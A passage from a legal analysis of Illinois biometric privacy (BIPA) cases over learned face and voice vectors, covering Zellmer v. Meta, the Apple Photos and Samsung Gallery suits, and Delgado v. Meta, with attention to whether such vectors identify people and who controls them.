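Facebook's evidence was mainly a declaration by Gary McCoy, one of its product managers. He said that a signature was an abstract string of numbers, computed through millions of pixel comparisons, which contained no information about the geometry of the face and did not correspond to features such as the eyes or nose. He added that nobody could reverse-engineer the numbers and that Facebook did not store them, so non-users were "anonymous to Facebook".

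Zellmer answered with three facts:

- Facebook could predict a person's age and gender from a signature. Judge Nelson replied that gender only halves the number of possible people, and that even together with age it does not identify anyone. The predictions were not always right either: Zellmer himself had "erroneously matched to a woman".
- Facebook's software turned on a "recognizable indicator" for a face. This meant only that the picture contained a face good enough to go on to alignment. It did not mean that Facebook recognised the person.
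- The signature included the x and y coordinates of the face within the photograph. These gave its position and size, but not whose face it was.

None of these facts directly contradicted McCoy. To get past summary judgment, Zellmer needed specific evidence from which a jury could find in his favour, and he offered nothing new on appeal. The opinion mentions no expert on his side who tried to match a non-user's signature to other pictures. It also does not discuss the DeepFace paper or Hashmi's analysis, which had been enough to get the users past the same stage six years earlier.

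The best defence of the result is that the court limited it to the evidence in the case, saying twice that its conclusion applied "on the record before us". It did not hold that learned vectors can never identify people, so a plaintiff with better evidence about a similar system could still win.

But McCoy's declaration left a gap that the court either missed or thought unimportant. Reverse-engineering a signature means working back from the numbers to the face or to some other fact about the person. Face recognition only has to compare the numbers with those from another picture. A signature could be impossible to reverse and still be very good at picking out one person, which is why Facebook computed it.

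### Which part of the system has to identify someone?

The toy vectors from the background section show the difficulty. Suppose Anna has a Facebook template and Ben does not. A friend uploads a picture of Ben, and the software gives it the signature (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). The distance to Anna's template is about 0.97, above the threshold of 0.3, so Facebook suggests no name. Ben then joins Facebook, turns on face recognition and gets the template (0.85, 0.15, 0.4). The friend uploads the same picture again. The software computes the same signature, but the distance to Ben's template is 0.07, so Facebook suggests tagging Ben.

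Ben's signature has not changed, and neither has the network that computed it. Facebook has only added a template to its database. Whether the signature "can identify" Ben therefore depends on what a court considers along with it:

| What the court considers | A user with a template | A non-user such as Zellmer |
|---|---|---|
| The signature alone | Cannot identify | Cannot identify |
| The signature and Facebook's templates | Can identify | Cannot identify |
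| The signature, the network and any named photograph that somebody has | Can identify | Can identify |
| Tag Suggestions as a whole | Identifies people | Identifies people, though not this one |

A signature alone identifies no one, but neither does a fingerprint. Considering the whole feature would lead to the opposite result, because its purpose was to put names to faces. Mintz's *String Of Numbers Or Identifier* observes that the court could have taken this "unitary" view, but instead divided the technology into its operational steps and examined the signature by itself. The court's conclusion fits the second row best, because Facebook had no template of Zellmer and its own comparison therefore could not correctly name him.

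That approach has practical advantages. Facebook would need users' consent before making their templates, and could then check new photographs against those templates without getting consent from every stranger in the photographs. The risk to a stranger was also much lower. Judge Ikuta had feared that Facebook could use templates to track people through millions of photographs, but it could not track Zellmer that way because it no longer had his signature.

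But the low risk came mostly from deletion, which has little to do with whether the numbers could identify him while they existed. Other words in the Act account for deletion better. In a footnote, Judge Nelson left open whether a company that creates a signature and deletes it almost at once has "collected" or "captured" anything. If the court had relied on those verbs, it could have protected brief comparisons without suggesting that the same numbers might fall outside the definition when a company keeps them.

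Goldman objects that the court appears to have asked whether a signature identifies someone without other data. Computer scientists routinely identify people by combining details that are not distinctive on their own. Suppose someone who uploads a picture has 200 acquaintances. A gender estimate might narrow them to 100, an age estimate to 10, and a caption mentioning the uploader's brother to one. Goldman gives the caption as an example of what Facebook could combine with a non-user's signature. The example is fair, but the caption might identify the brother without face recognition, so it doesn't show how much the signature contributes. A picture of Zellmer labeled with his name elsewhere would have been better evidence, if he had shown that Facebook's network could match it to his signature.

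*Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero 2025, *University of Chicago Law Review*) accepts that an identifier must be able to identify one particular person, but argues that it should be enough if anyone could use it that way. Section 10 does not specify who has to do the identifying. A company that collects face scans without names might sell them to a data broker that has the names, and the people scanned would be no better off than if the company had the names itself.

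Ferrero nevertheless agrees with the result in *Zellmer*, because Facebook's signatures were abstract numbers that did not reveal face geometry. The article treats Samsung's face templates differently because someone could compare them with pictures of known people. This distinction is hard to maintain, since anyone with Facebook's network could have made the same comparison with a stored signature, and learned vectors are abstract numbers whichever company computes them. Facebook's deletion of its signatures again explains the difference better.

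Under an "anybody" test, almost any face vector could count as identifying, because someone with enough effort and data could link it to a person. Perkins Coie's *Biometric Identifiers Must Identify*, by lawyers who defend companies against BIPA claims, asks whether data would still count as unable to identify someone if doing so required "significant engineering effort", and whether identifying someone requires a name or something less. The Ninth Circuit answered neither question. A legislature that wants to cover data able to identify people could settle them by specifying whose abilities count and which other data and tools courts should assume those parties have.

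### How courts have received *Zellmer*

Judge Nelson overstated the agreement when he wrote that there was already a "broad consensus" that identifiers must be able to identify. Ferrero cites two contrary Illinois federal rulings from earlier in 2024. In *Konow v. Brink's*, Chief Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer found that BIPA's plain language did not support a "uniquely identifying" requirement. In *Brown v. AS Beauty Group*, less than four weeks before *Zellmer*, Judge LaShonda Hunt rejected the same narrow reading. Even Morrison Foerster's *Getting BIPA Right*, which argued for the requirement in May 2024, acknowledged that not all district courts read the text that way.

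The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not bind courts in Illinois, and federal courts elsewhere usually defer to the Seventh Circuit on Illinois law. In October 2024, Cybersecurity Law Report's *Aftermath of the Ninth Circuit BIPA Liability Shake‑Up in Zellmer v. Meta* reported that district courts in the Seventh Circuit had not agreed with the ruling, and warned of a possible split. But Ferrero found that the lower courts that had cited *Zellmer* by early 2025 went further than the Ninth Circuit, requiring that the company itself be able to identify the person whose data it collected.

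Ferrero discusses three of these rulings. In *Tibbs v. Arlo Technologies*, delivery drivers complained that home security cameras had scanned their faces. A California judge seemed to accept that the camera company had to be capable of identifying the drivers, but found that they had alleged enough. In *G.T. v. Samsung*, an Illinois federal judge dismissed the complaint partly because the phone owners had not alleged that Samsung could use the face templates to identify them. In *Hartman v. Meta*, a case about face filters, another Illinois federal judge found it enough at that stage that the plaintiffs had given Meta usernames and passwords and, for a children's version of the service, the children's names.

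The requirement that the company itself be able to identify the person is older than *Zellmer*. The *Samsung* judge also relied on *Daichendt v. CVS Pharmacy*, a 2022 case about passport photographs. According to Ferrero, the plaintiffs first lost because they had not alleged that CVS knew their names or addresses. The judge let the case continue after they amended the complaint to say that they had typed their names, email addresses and phone numbers into a terminal in the shop before the scan. Under this rule, whether a face scan is an identifier can depend on whether the shop also asks for an email address.

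A customer can therefore satisfy the rule fairly easily, but a bystander will have difficulty because, as Ferrero points out, non-users by definition give the company no other personal information. The Ninth Circuit had held that BIPA protects people with no connection to the company, but a test based on what a person has told the company would again exclude many of them.

Neither the Illinois Supreme Court nor the legislature had settled the matter when Ferrero wrote in 2025. Courts have since decided several cases without resolving it. In January 2026 a state appeals court ruled for the defendants in *Salinas v. Arthur Schuman Midwest, LLC* (2026) because there was no evidence that they had collected or obtained biometric data, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary. In April a federal judge dismissed a suit over a service for sharing photographs of events at Northwestern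 University. Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026) reports that the complaint did not adequately allege that the service had collected identifiers or biometric information. *Northwestern Escapes Event-Photos Biometric Suit, For Now* (Berg, 2026) adds that the plaintiff may try again with more detail.

The Seventh Circuit had two opportunities in 2026 to decide whether a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone, but it did not decide the question in either case. In *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks*, about a tool for trying on glasses online, the seller did not dispute that facial geometry was a biometric identifier, according to Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption*. The court decided the Samsung appeal on control of the data. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains*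 (2026) notes that the Samsung ruling binds federal district courts in Illinois. Those courts have no binding ruling on the identification question.

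## Apple Photos and Samsung Gallery: learned vectors and control of the data

Apple's Photos app and Samsung's Gallery app both find the faces in a phone owner's pictures, turn them into vectors and group pictures of the same person. Owners of both kinds of phone sued under BIPA. The Seventh Circuit ended the Samsung case on 7 August 2026, and less than eight weeks later a federal judge in southern Illinois refused to end most of the Apple case. Neither court decided whether the vectors were biometric identifiers. The outcomes differed mainly because some of Apple's vectors had left the phone.

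### How the two features work

Apple installs Photos on iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TVs, and users cannot uninstall it. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) describes the software based on the judge's 34-page order. A neural network checks every photograph for faces, facial landmarks and upper bodies, and draws a box around each face and torso. The software cuts a "face crop" and a "torso crop" from these boxes. It also computes a faceprint, a vector of 128 numbers (the same length that Google's FaceNet used), and groups pictures with similar faceprints in the People album. Users can name each group, but the grouping works without names.

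The plaintiffs who sued Samsung alleged that its Gallery app works similarly. Judge Lindsay Jenkins of the Northern District of Illinois summarized their allegations in a 2024 ruling, *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America Inc.* (FindLaw). They said that Gallery scans each new picture, creates a "face template" from any face it finds, converts features of the template into vectors, and groups pictures whose vectors are close enough. They also said that the app measures the spacing, width and depth of features such as the eyes, nose and chin. The plaintiffs never had to prove these allegations because the case did not proceed beyond the complaint.

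The Apple record is therefore the better guide to the technology, because both sides have had years to collect documents, question witnesses and hire experts.

### From *Hazlitt* to a class of 6.5 million

The Apple suit began in an Illinois state court in 2020, and Apple moved it to federal court. Its early rulings are titled *Hazlitt v. Apple* and its later ones *Doe v. Apple*. Hunton's *BIPA Lawsuit Proceeds Against Apple in Federal Court* reports that Chief Judge Nancy Rosenstengel of the Southern District of Illinois refused to dismiss the suit in November 2020. Apple had argued that its faceprints were anonymous and that an "identifier" had to identify an actual person. The judge found that reading "too narrow". She thought it was enough that the plaintiffs had alleged Photos used an algorithm to identify the device's owner. On her approach, BIPA could cover data that could identify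 someone, even if Apple had never linked the data to a name.

She left another defence open. Top Class Actions quotes her remark that "it may be that Apple cannot access any data stored on the device".

Apple relied on that point in 2021. It argued that owners could erase whatever was on their devices, that only they knew who was in their pictures, and that nothing suggested Apple had kept a right to look at a phone after selling it. The plaintiffs alleged that owners could not open the faceprint database, delete it or turn the feature off, and that only Apple could get at the data. Judge Rosenstengel held that these allegations amounted to "complete and exclusive control". She counted Apple's design decisions as part of that control, including what data the software collected and how long it kept the data. After the parties exchanged evidence, the plaintiffs amended their complaint to say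 that faceprints also went to Apple's servers.

The next dispute, over whether millions of owners could sue together, was procedural, but it depended on what an identifier is. Apple argued that a faceprint identified nobody unless the owner had labelled the album with an accurate first and last name. One owner might type a full name, another "Mum" and a third nothing, so a court would have to examine the labels phone by phone. Apple relied mainly on a case about Instagram usernames such as "artistbarbie", in which the court could not tell whether the usernames identified people without looking at each one.

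The plaintiffs replied in August 2024, in Docket Alarm's *Reply in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion to Certify Class* (2024), that the Instagram case arose under an Illinois publicity rights law that defines identity partly by a person's name, and that BIPA has no such definition. They added that Apple knew who its customers were because they gave it a name and an email address when they set up a device and an Apple ID.

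On 5 June 2026 Judge Rosenstengel agreed that the question of whether Apple could identify users from their faceprints, "alone or in combination with users' personal information", could be answered once for the whole class. She described faceprints as vectors that "uniquely identify face images" without attaching a name. The answer depended on Apple's systems, not on anyone's labels. Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026) quotes much of her reasoning. The plaintiffs estimate that the class has as many as 6.5 million members, which at $1,000 to $5,000 each comes to between $6.5 billion and $32.5 billion. An appeals court declined to review the decision, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Apple Photos Privacy Case Advances, With Up to $32.5 Billion Alleged Exposure* two days before the Samsung ruling.

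The phrase "uniquely identify face images" does little to establish whether a vector identifies a person, since a random serial number would also uniquely identify an image. In the toy example from the background section, Anna's two photographs got two different vectors, and neither was unique to Anna. The vectors were useful because they were close to each other and far from Ben's.

According to 9to5Mac, the main group in the class is every Illinois citizen whose own Apple device had put a photograph of them into a People album since September 2016. This covers device owners but not friends who appear in their photographs. Because every member has given Apple a name, the plaintiffs avoided the problem that defeated Clayton Zellmer, who had no Facebook account.

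An Apple ID supplies only one name for a photo library that contains many faces. If Anna's phone holds 900 pictures of Anna and 400 of Ben, the account identifies Anna as the phone's owner but doesn't name Ben. Someone still has to work out that the larger group is Anna, perhaps because it includes most of the pictures from the front camera. That guess would usually be right, but it depends on other information about the pictures as well as on the 128 numbers.

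### Is a faceprint a scan of face geometry?

Months before Judge Rosenstengel certified the class, both sides had asked the court to rule in their favor without a trial. In September 2025, the plaintiffs argued that Apple had undisputedly harvested biometric data to identify and group people, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs suing Apple in BIPA case over Photos app* (2025). MLex's *Apple files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2025) reports Apple's argument that years of evidence had proved that BIPA did not apply to the feature.

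Judge Rosenstengel turned down the plaintiffs' request and most of Apple's on 30 September 2026. The parties agreed that Apple had published no policy for retaining and destroying the data from Photos' face recognition, had given no notice and had obtained no written consent. If BIPA covers the faceprints and Apple possessed or collected them, then, Apple has little left to say about whether it complied. Rijo reports that the judge left three questions of fact:

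- whether a faceprint is a scan of face geometry;
- whether it can identify a person;
- whether Apple controls the faceprints that stay on users' devices.

The first is the question that Facebook's settlement with its users left undecided. The judge's description of the software partly supports each side. The network "detects faces and face landmarks", which suggests geometry, but it "does not map the coordinates of the face". Both statements concern the stage at which the software finds and crops a face. A network can use landmarks to find a face without including their positions in the vector, so evidence about detection does not by itself show what the 128 numbers contain.

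Little of the expert evidence on that point is public. The plaintiffs' 2024 brief cites a report by an expert named Hashmi, apparently the Atif Hashmi who had examined Facebook's code on behalf of its users, along with testimony from five witnesses and several documents from Apple's files. The public version redacts nearly all of this evidence about the software, but it shows that the plaintiffs were responding to Apple's claim that whether the data could identify someone varied from user to user.

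According to Cult of Mac, Apple has argued that nobody can re-create a face from the vectors, that Apple has no access to them, and that they cannot be tied to a particular user. Facebook's product manager also said that nobody could re-create a face from its face signatures. Both companies' claims about re-creating faces have the same weakness, because face recognition only has to compare vectors.

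The claim is more relevant to geometry. If nothing about the shape of a face can be recovered from its faceprint, the faceprint can hardly be a scan of that shape. But a vector could contain several facial measurements and still not be enough to re-create the whole face. An expert could run an easier test, such as training a simple model to predict the distance between a person's eyes, relative to the width of the face, from the faceprint alone. Accurate predictions for new faces would show that the faceprint contains geometric information, even though no engineer programmed the network to measure anything. Predictions no better than guessing the average would support Apple, at least for that measurement.

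Even after a clear result, someone would have to decide whether numbers that carry information about face geometry, mixed with much else, are a "scan" of it. They could be under Judge James Donato's dictionary reading in the Facebook case, which required only a systematic examination that yields data about the arrangement of a face's parts. They would not be if the phrase requires express measurements, as Facebook maintained.

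The experts' disagreement about what the vectors represent is a reason for a trial. But the judge based part of her account of the software on undisputed facts, so a jury would partly be deciding what the statute means, as in the Facebook case. That is an uncertain way to settle a definition, because a verdict would not bind the next court and two juries could give different answers about the same 128 numbers.

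### Face crops

Apple won on the face crops, probably because section 10 of BIPA excludes photographs and a face crop is just a smaller photograph. The software has to find a face to crop it, but the resulting picture contains no measurements. The torso crops would be an even weaker basis for a claim, because the only geometry the Act lists is that of hands and faces.

The exclusion of photographs barely limited the claims against Google and Shutterfly, since judges held that a template made from a photograph was different from the photograph. Here it seems to have removed part of a claim. AppleInsider's *Apple Photos faceprint privacy lawsuit pared down a bit, will continue* (2026) reports that Judge Rosenstengel also dissolved one of the three classes she had certified in June. Rijo describes it as the group whose claim rested only on cropped photographs.

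That group appears to cover people who stored their photographs in iCloud, Apple's online storage service, and had an album labelled with their name or another identifier. If so, the result is odd. A reader can identify someone from a picture of a face with a name attached but not from an unlabelled list of 128 numbers, yet only the numbers might still be a biometric identifier. A closed list can produce this result because BIPA regulates only the kinds of data it names, and some other data identify people much more directly.

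### Grouping without naming

The Samsung plaintiffs had no such record. Judge Jenkins dismissed their complaint in July 2024 on two separate grounds, one of which was that the face templates and vectors were neither biometric identifiers nor biometric information. She agreed with the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Zellmer*, issued about five weeks earlier, that a listed item must be able to identify someone, and wrote that a face scan "is meaningless if there is no way to determine who it belongs to".

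Judge Jenkins then had to decide what counts as identifying a person. The plaintiffs said that Gallery recognised a person "among the sea of faces" in hundreds or thousands of pictures. Samsung replied that the software could match pictures of the same person but could not determine who that person was. She agreed with Samsung, because the software grouped unidentified faces and the owner could choose to add names.

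The description is accurate, but it treats the owner's contribution and the software's as more separate than they are. If Gallery has stacked 200 pictures of Anna and the owner labels the stack "Anna", the next picture of her that the software adds to the stack has a name before anyone has looked at it. The owner supplied the name, and the software used the vectors to match it to the new picture. Adding the label therefore made it possible to identify Anna from the vectors, although it did not change them.

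Judge Jenkins also addressed contrary rulings, placing *Hazlitt* and *Rivera v. Google* among the cases in which plaintiffs had alleged some further means of identification. That distinction works for *Hazlitt*, because the plaintiffs had alleged that Photos identified the device's owner. It is less convincing for *Rivera*, where later evidence showed that the software grouped similar faces within a private account and a user labelled one of the groups, which is close to what Gallery does.

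She allowed the plaintiffs to try again. Their next complaint also failed, and later that year she dismissed the case for good.

### Control of the data

The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal without ruling on identification. Writing for the court in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated* (FindLaw), Judge Lee assumed that the templates were covered and considered whether Samsung possessed or collected them.

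BIPA does not define "possession" or "collect". For "possession", the court used a meaning that the Illinois Supreme Court had given under another statute, by which a person possesses a thing if he or she "has or takes control" of it or holds it at his or her disposal. For "collect", "capture" and "obtain", it relied on that court's statement, in a case about fingerprint scans at White Castle restaurants, that the verbs in section 15(b) "all mean to gain control". A company must therefore publish a policy if it has control of the data, and get consent if it gains control.

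These definitions did not decide the case, because the plaintiffs said that Samsung did have control. They said it had written the software, determined what the software recorded and where, and given owners no way to switch it off. The court also had to distinguish control of the software from control of the data, a distinction it took from two earlier cases.

In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court considered the features that unlock Apple devices with a fingerprint or a face. The plaintiffs argued that Apple collected their data because Apple's software did. The court replied that this "equates the product with the company", and that the user used the device and its software as tools to capture her own biometric information. In *Bhavilai v. Microsoft* (2024), a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a similar claim about face scanning in a Windows photo app, finding that the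 plaintiff had confused "providing the tool versus using the tool". Mayer Brown describes these cases and *Hazlitt* as competing lines of authority, and the Seventh Circuit chose the line of *Barnett* and *Bhavilai*.

Judge Lee illustrated the choice with a camera lucida, a drawing aid that uses a prism to cast an image of a person onto paper so that an artist can trace it. An artist who sketches portraits with one and keeps them in a portfolio could be said to capture the sitters' facial features. The company that made the prism has no control over the portfolio, and the artist might use the device only to draw bowls of fruit.

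The comparison works well for access because, as far as the complaint showed, Samsung could no more look at the templates on somebody's phone than the prism maker could look through the artist's portfolio. It works less well for the decision to measure a face. An artist picks a sitter and draws every line, while Gallery, as the plaintiffs described it, automatically measured every face in every saved picture. Judge Lee conceded that phones are more advanced than prisms and that the example might "stretch BIPA beyond its limits".

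*Barnett* was also an easier case than Samsung's because people chose to use Touch ID and Face ID, and could turn them off and delete the data. Samsung's customers alleged that they could do neither. Judge Jenkins had dismissed this difference, reasoning that possession need not be exclusive, so Samsung could possess the data whether or not the device's owner could delete them. The logic is sound, but a company that decides what a device will record, and prevents its owner from stopping it, has more influence over the data than the maker of an ordinary tool. Judge Rosenstengel had treated that influence as control in 2021. After *Samsung*, a plaintiff needs something more, such as the company's ability to "access, modify, or use" the data.

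If Samsung does not collect the templates, it is unclear who does. Under *Barnett*, the user captures her own data, so she needs no written consent, but a photo gallery also contains other people's faces. BIPA's definition of a private entity includes individuals, so the same reasoning might mean that a phone owner must give friends written notice and get a signed release before photographing them. None of these judges suggested that, and Judge Edmond Chang had doubted in *Rivera* that the Act would apply to people organising pictures at home. But if the phone owner has no duty to those friends either, then nobody does under the Act for a template on that phone.

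The plaintiffs also pointed out that owners could back up their photographs to Samsung's servers until September 2021. Samsung had written in its privacy policy that it "may collect" biometrics. The court would not infer from this that the backups included the templates. Judge Lee acknowledged that a company knows far more about its software than its customers do, but said that plaintiffs can learn a lot from patents and other public documents.

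The history of the Apple case suggests that this may be too demanding. The plaintiffs got past the first stage in 2021 on a theory of control that the Seventh Circuit has now rejected. They did not allege that faceprints reached Apple's servers until they amended their complaint, after obtaining evidence from Apple. If the *Samsung* rule had applied in 2021, the case might have ended before they had the evidence that now sustains it.

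### Encrypted copies on Apple's servers

Photos synchronises its data among a person's devices through iCloud. According to Cult of Mac, court records show that Apple also stores faceprints on its own servers for people who have turned on iCloud Photos, use at least 10 gigabytes of storage and have at least 5,000 photographs and videos. In certifying the class, Judge Rosenstengel had already found evidence that Apple collected faceprints and "automatically uploaded them to the iCloud Photo Library". The Samsung plaintiffs could only speculate about similar uploads.

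At a hearing on 27 August 2026, Apple argued that Photos could not have violated BIPA because end-to-end encryption kept the company from reading the data it stored (Swift, 2026, *Apple battles over encryption protections for biometrics in US Photos app case*). With this kind of encryption, a phone scrambles the data before sending them, and only the user's own devices hold the key. The plaintiffs' lawyer told the judge that Photos was "fundamentally different" from using a face to unlock an iPhone, the kind of feature at issue in *Barnett*, which Apple had won.

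Judge Rosenstengel rejected the encryption argument in her September order. According to Rijo, the judge held that a company controls data it can lock, move or delete, even if it can't read that data.

The ordinary meaning of possession supports her. A storage firm possesses a customer's locked trunk even without the key, because it can move, withhold or destroy the trunk. The Seventh Circuit required only "some degree" of control, and its definition of possession includes holding a thing at one's disposal.

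But Apple could reasonably reply that a company has very little ability to access, modify or use encrypted facial geometry data. Judge Lee listed that ability among the things the Samsung plaintiffs had failed to allege. Apple might also say that what it holds is not a scan of anything until somebody decrypts it. BIPA covers data "regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared", which would seem to include encrypted data. But those words are in the definition of biometric information, which excludes anything derived from a photograph. The plaintiffs may therefore have to show that an encrypted faceprint is still a biometric identifier, and the definition of that term does not mention conversion.

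Encryption did not help Apple with the statute's verb, but it could matter when the court reaches identification. Apple cannot compare encrypted faceprints, so it cannot use the copies on its servers to identify anyone, although the user's phone can identify people. If a faceprint counts as an identifier only when the company itself can identify the person, as several federal judges in Illinois have held, encryption may be a strong defence. The defence is much weaker if it is enough that somebody could identify the person.

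Apple's position after *Samsung* looks strong for faceprints that never leave the phone, but the judge also left for trial whether Apple controls them. The plaintiffs will need evidence of what Apple can do to a phone it has already sold, and they could point to software updates. Biometric Update's *Apple wins US biometric privacy case on appeal* noted that the court in *Barnett* had not decided whether updates give Apple some control. An update could in principle copy, alter or erase every faceprint on a device. But nearly every phone maker sends updates, and if the mere possibility of such an update were enough to show control, the Seventh Circuit's decision would protect hardly anyone.

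The rulings on control so far line up as follows:

| Case | Where the data were | Ruling on control |
|---|---|---|
| *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2021) | On the device, where allegedly only Apple could reach them | Plaintiffs alleged enough; the Seventh Circuit has since preferred the opposite view |
| *Barnett v. Apple* (2022) | On the device, where users could delete them | Apple did not possess or collect them |
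| *Bhavilai v. Microsoft* (2024) | Not on Microsoft's hardware | Microsoft only provided a tool |
| *G.T. v. Samsung* (2026) | On the device, where users allegedly could not turn the feature off | Plaintiffs did not allege control of the data |
| *Doe v. Apple* (2026), device copies | On the device | Left for trial |
| *Doe v. Apple* (2026), synced copies | On Apple's servers, encrypted | Encryption does not end control |

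### When the verb decides the case

The arguments about photographs, geometry and identification all concerned the definitions in section 10. The court assumed in the plaintiffs' favour that the templates met a definition, but Samsung won on the verbs in section 15. So the Act might cover face templates in general and still not apply to a phone maker whose software creates millions of them.

Coverage can then change without any change in the technology. If Samsung released an update that copied each template to its servers, the network, the vectors and the stacks of pictures on the phone would stay the same, but Samsung could no longer rely on the ruling it won in August. Mayer Brown advises companies to create and store the data only on the user's device, keep no ability to access them, and preferably let users switch the feature off and delete what it made. The firm adds that companies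 whose data go to a server will probably need another defence.

There is a good argument for drawing the line here. The legislature worried about what happens when someone's biometric data are compromised, and a thief who breaks into a company's servers can get far more faces than one who steals a phone. Judge Lee made a related point when he said templates that stay on a person's own device are far from the statute's "heartland". His examples of the heartland were employers, an amusement park and a cafeteria vending system that collected fingerprints or hand scans.

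Relying on the verb also makes a judge's work easier. The Samsung judges did not need an expert on neural networks, because courts have interpreted "possession" for centuries and it is easier to prove where a file is than what 128 learned numbers represent.

The disadvantage is that the same verbs apply to everything on the list. *Barnett* was about unlocking a phone, partly with fingerprints, and the Seventh Circuit used it to decide a case about photo albums. The same rule will now apply in federal court to a voiceprint on a smart speaker or an iris scan on a headset, though the risks may be different. Legislators may spend most of their effort on the technical noun, but an ordinary word beside it can decide more cases. The word "developer" has a comparable role in laws on frontier AI.

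Whether the company possesses or collects the data has mattered less in the Apple case than in the Samsung case. Now that the encryption argument is gone, the court is back to the question of whether the synced copies contain biometric identifiers, and a jury may have to decide whether 128 numbers that a network learned to compute are a scan of someone's face geometry.

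## Voice recordings at Meta and Apple: capability that is never used

Samsung won because its customers had not plausibly alleged that it controlled the face templates on their phones. In *Delgado v. Meta Platforms*, Meta accepts that it collected recordings of users' voices, but says it never turned them into anything that could identify a speaker. Natalie Delgado argues that BIPA applies because Meta could have done so. In May 2026 a federal judge in California refused to end her case without a trial.

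### Recordings, speech features and speaker vectors

BIPA lists "voiceprint" as a biometric identifier but does not define it. Software can represent a voice in at least three forms, and "voiceprint" describes some of them better than others.

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, often 16,000 per second. At that rate, a three-second recording of Anna saying "turn on the lights" contains 48,000 numbers.

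To transcribe the sentence, speech recognition software typically cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, perhaps one every hundredth of a second, and measures how much energy each slice has at different frequencies. With 80 frequency bands, Anna's three-second recording becomes about 300 lists of 80 numbers, which engineers call feature vectors. The software then uses these lists to work out which words she said.

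A speaker recognition system condenses a whole recording into one vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Its developers train a network to give similar vectors to recordings of the same person, much as Google's researchers trained FaceNet on faces. Suppose Anna says "turn on the lights" and "what time is it?", and Ben also says "turn on the lights". A transcription system should produce the same text for Anna's and Ben's requests to turn on the lights. A speaker recognition system should give Anna's two recordings similar vectors, although the words are different.

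Feature vectors made for transcription still carry much of what makes Anna's voice distinctive, and speaker recognition networks often take the same kind of vectors as input. The original recording carries even more, since it contains everything software could later compute from it. If the legal test is whether somebody could identify Anna after further processing, her recording will meet it whenever her speaker vector does. A capability test can therefore separate recordings from voiceprints only if it limits the processing a court may assume.

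The ordinary meaning of "voiceprint" is of limited help. In 2021 Biometric Update gave the general definition as a pattern of "curved lines and whorls" made by a machine that measures vocal sounds to identify a speaker. The pattern resembles a spectrogram, a picture of the energy in a voice at each frequency over time. A speech recogniser's feature vectors are much closer to that picture than a speaker vector is. But the definition also refers to the purpose of identifying a speaker, and a speech recogniser is meant to find the words.

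BIPA's exclusions don't settle the matter either, because they mention photographs but not sound recordings. Meta therefore has to rely on the meaning of "voiceprint" itself. In *Rivera*, Judge Chang assumed that a journalist could record a voice without making a voiceprint, but he didn't need to decide what a voiceprint requires beyond a recording.

### The 2024 ruling in *Delgado*

Delgado, an Illinois citizen, had dictated messages in Messenger, sent recordings of her voice and made audio calls. She sued Meta in August 2023. Meta's terms of service specified California law, but Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied BIPA, partly because California's privacy act protects only California residents (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

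A later case suggests how much that choice can matter. Nicholas Robinson, a California resident, sued Meta under an anti-hacking law for allegedly collecting his voiceprint during a Messenger call. MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026) reports that another judge of the same court dismissed the suit in September 2026 because Robinson had consented by accepting the terms of service. General terms of service may not satisfy BIPA's stricter rules on notice and consent.

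Meta argued that Delgado had described only voice recordings, and that BIPA did not apply unless Meta had actually identified her from them. Judge Illston rejected the second argument, following Illinois federal rulings that define a voiceprint as data unique to a person that "could be used to identify someone". Bloomberg Government's *State Privacy Laws Poised to Fight Unauthorized Voice Cloning* calls this the general rule under BIPA.

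The rulings she cited apply slightly different tests. In some, the court considered what the data could do. In *Daichendt v. CVS*, the case about passport photographs, the court considered whether collecting the data had made the company "capable of determining their identities". These tests can give different results, because a recording may be distinctive enough for an expert to recognise the speaker even though the company has nothing to compare it with. A company may also know who sent a voice message because the sender was logged in, without analysing the voice.

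Delgado's complaint relied on a Facebook patent and Meta's US privacy notice. The patent, which Facebook applied for in December 2016 and received in March 2020, describes making a "digital voiceprint" from a user's speech. In one example, Jan is watching television at Marsha's house. Marsha's device picks up Jan's voice, identifies her from her voiceprint and her connection to Marsha on the social network, and chooses content and advertisements for both of them. In another, a Bluetooth beacon in a shop picks up a customer's voice. Since January 2023, the privacy notice had listed "voice recordings which may be used to identify you" among the data Meta might collect.

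Meta replied that a patent only gives a company the right to stop others from using an invention, and that it had written the notice to comply with a California law covering ordinary recordings. The reply about the patent is stronger, since companies patent many things they never build. The judge pointed out that the notice applied to the whole United States, and it explicitly mentioned identification. She found the documents sufficient at that stage. Borrowing from a 2022 ruling about a voice assistant at McDonald's drive-throughs, she called the inference that Meta had collected a voiceprint reasonable, "though far from proven".

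The judge did not decide whether a voiceprint must be more than a recording, because Delgado had alleged that Meta did more than record people. According to the complaint, Meta had used their speech to refine an acoustic model until it could recognise a particular speaker. The 2024 ruling therefore concerned data that Meta had allegedly made but not used.

### The evidence of capability

During discovery, Meta limited its answers to technology it had "set up" to analyse the voices of Illinois users of Facebook or Messenger. It argued that Delgado's questions about whether it could "create" other data from the recordings had nothing to do with BIPA. Judge Illston ordered fuller answers in the same court's *Order re: Discovery Dispute* (2025). By then the Ninth Circuit had decided *Zellmer*, the case about Facebook's face signatures, and both sides relied on it. She read *Zellmer* to mean that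 BIPA applies if a company could identify someone, and concluded that Delgado was entitled to find out what Meta could do. She left Meta's legal objection for later.

Her decision on that objection came in May 2026 and stayed sealed until 25 June, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm that advises employers, reports that Delgado had produced evidence of systems that could link recordings to users' identities, including through links between recordings and accounts and through "probabilistic matching". That term generally means estimating how likely two records are to belong to the same person. *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, an article by the compliance company Kaamel, adds that the judge relied on expert opinions and on records of Meta's systems.

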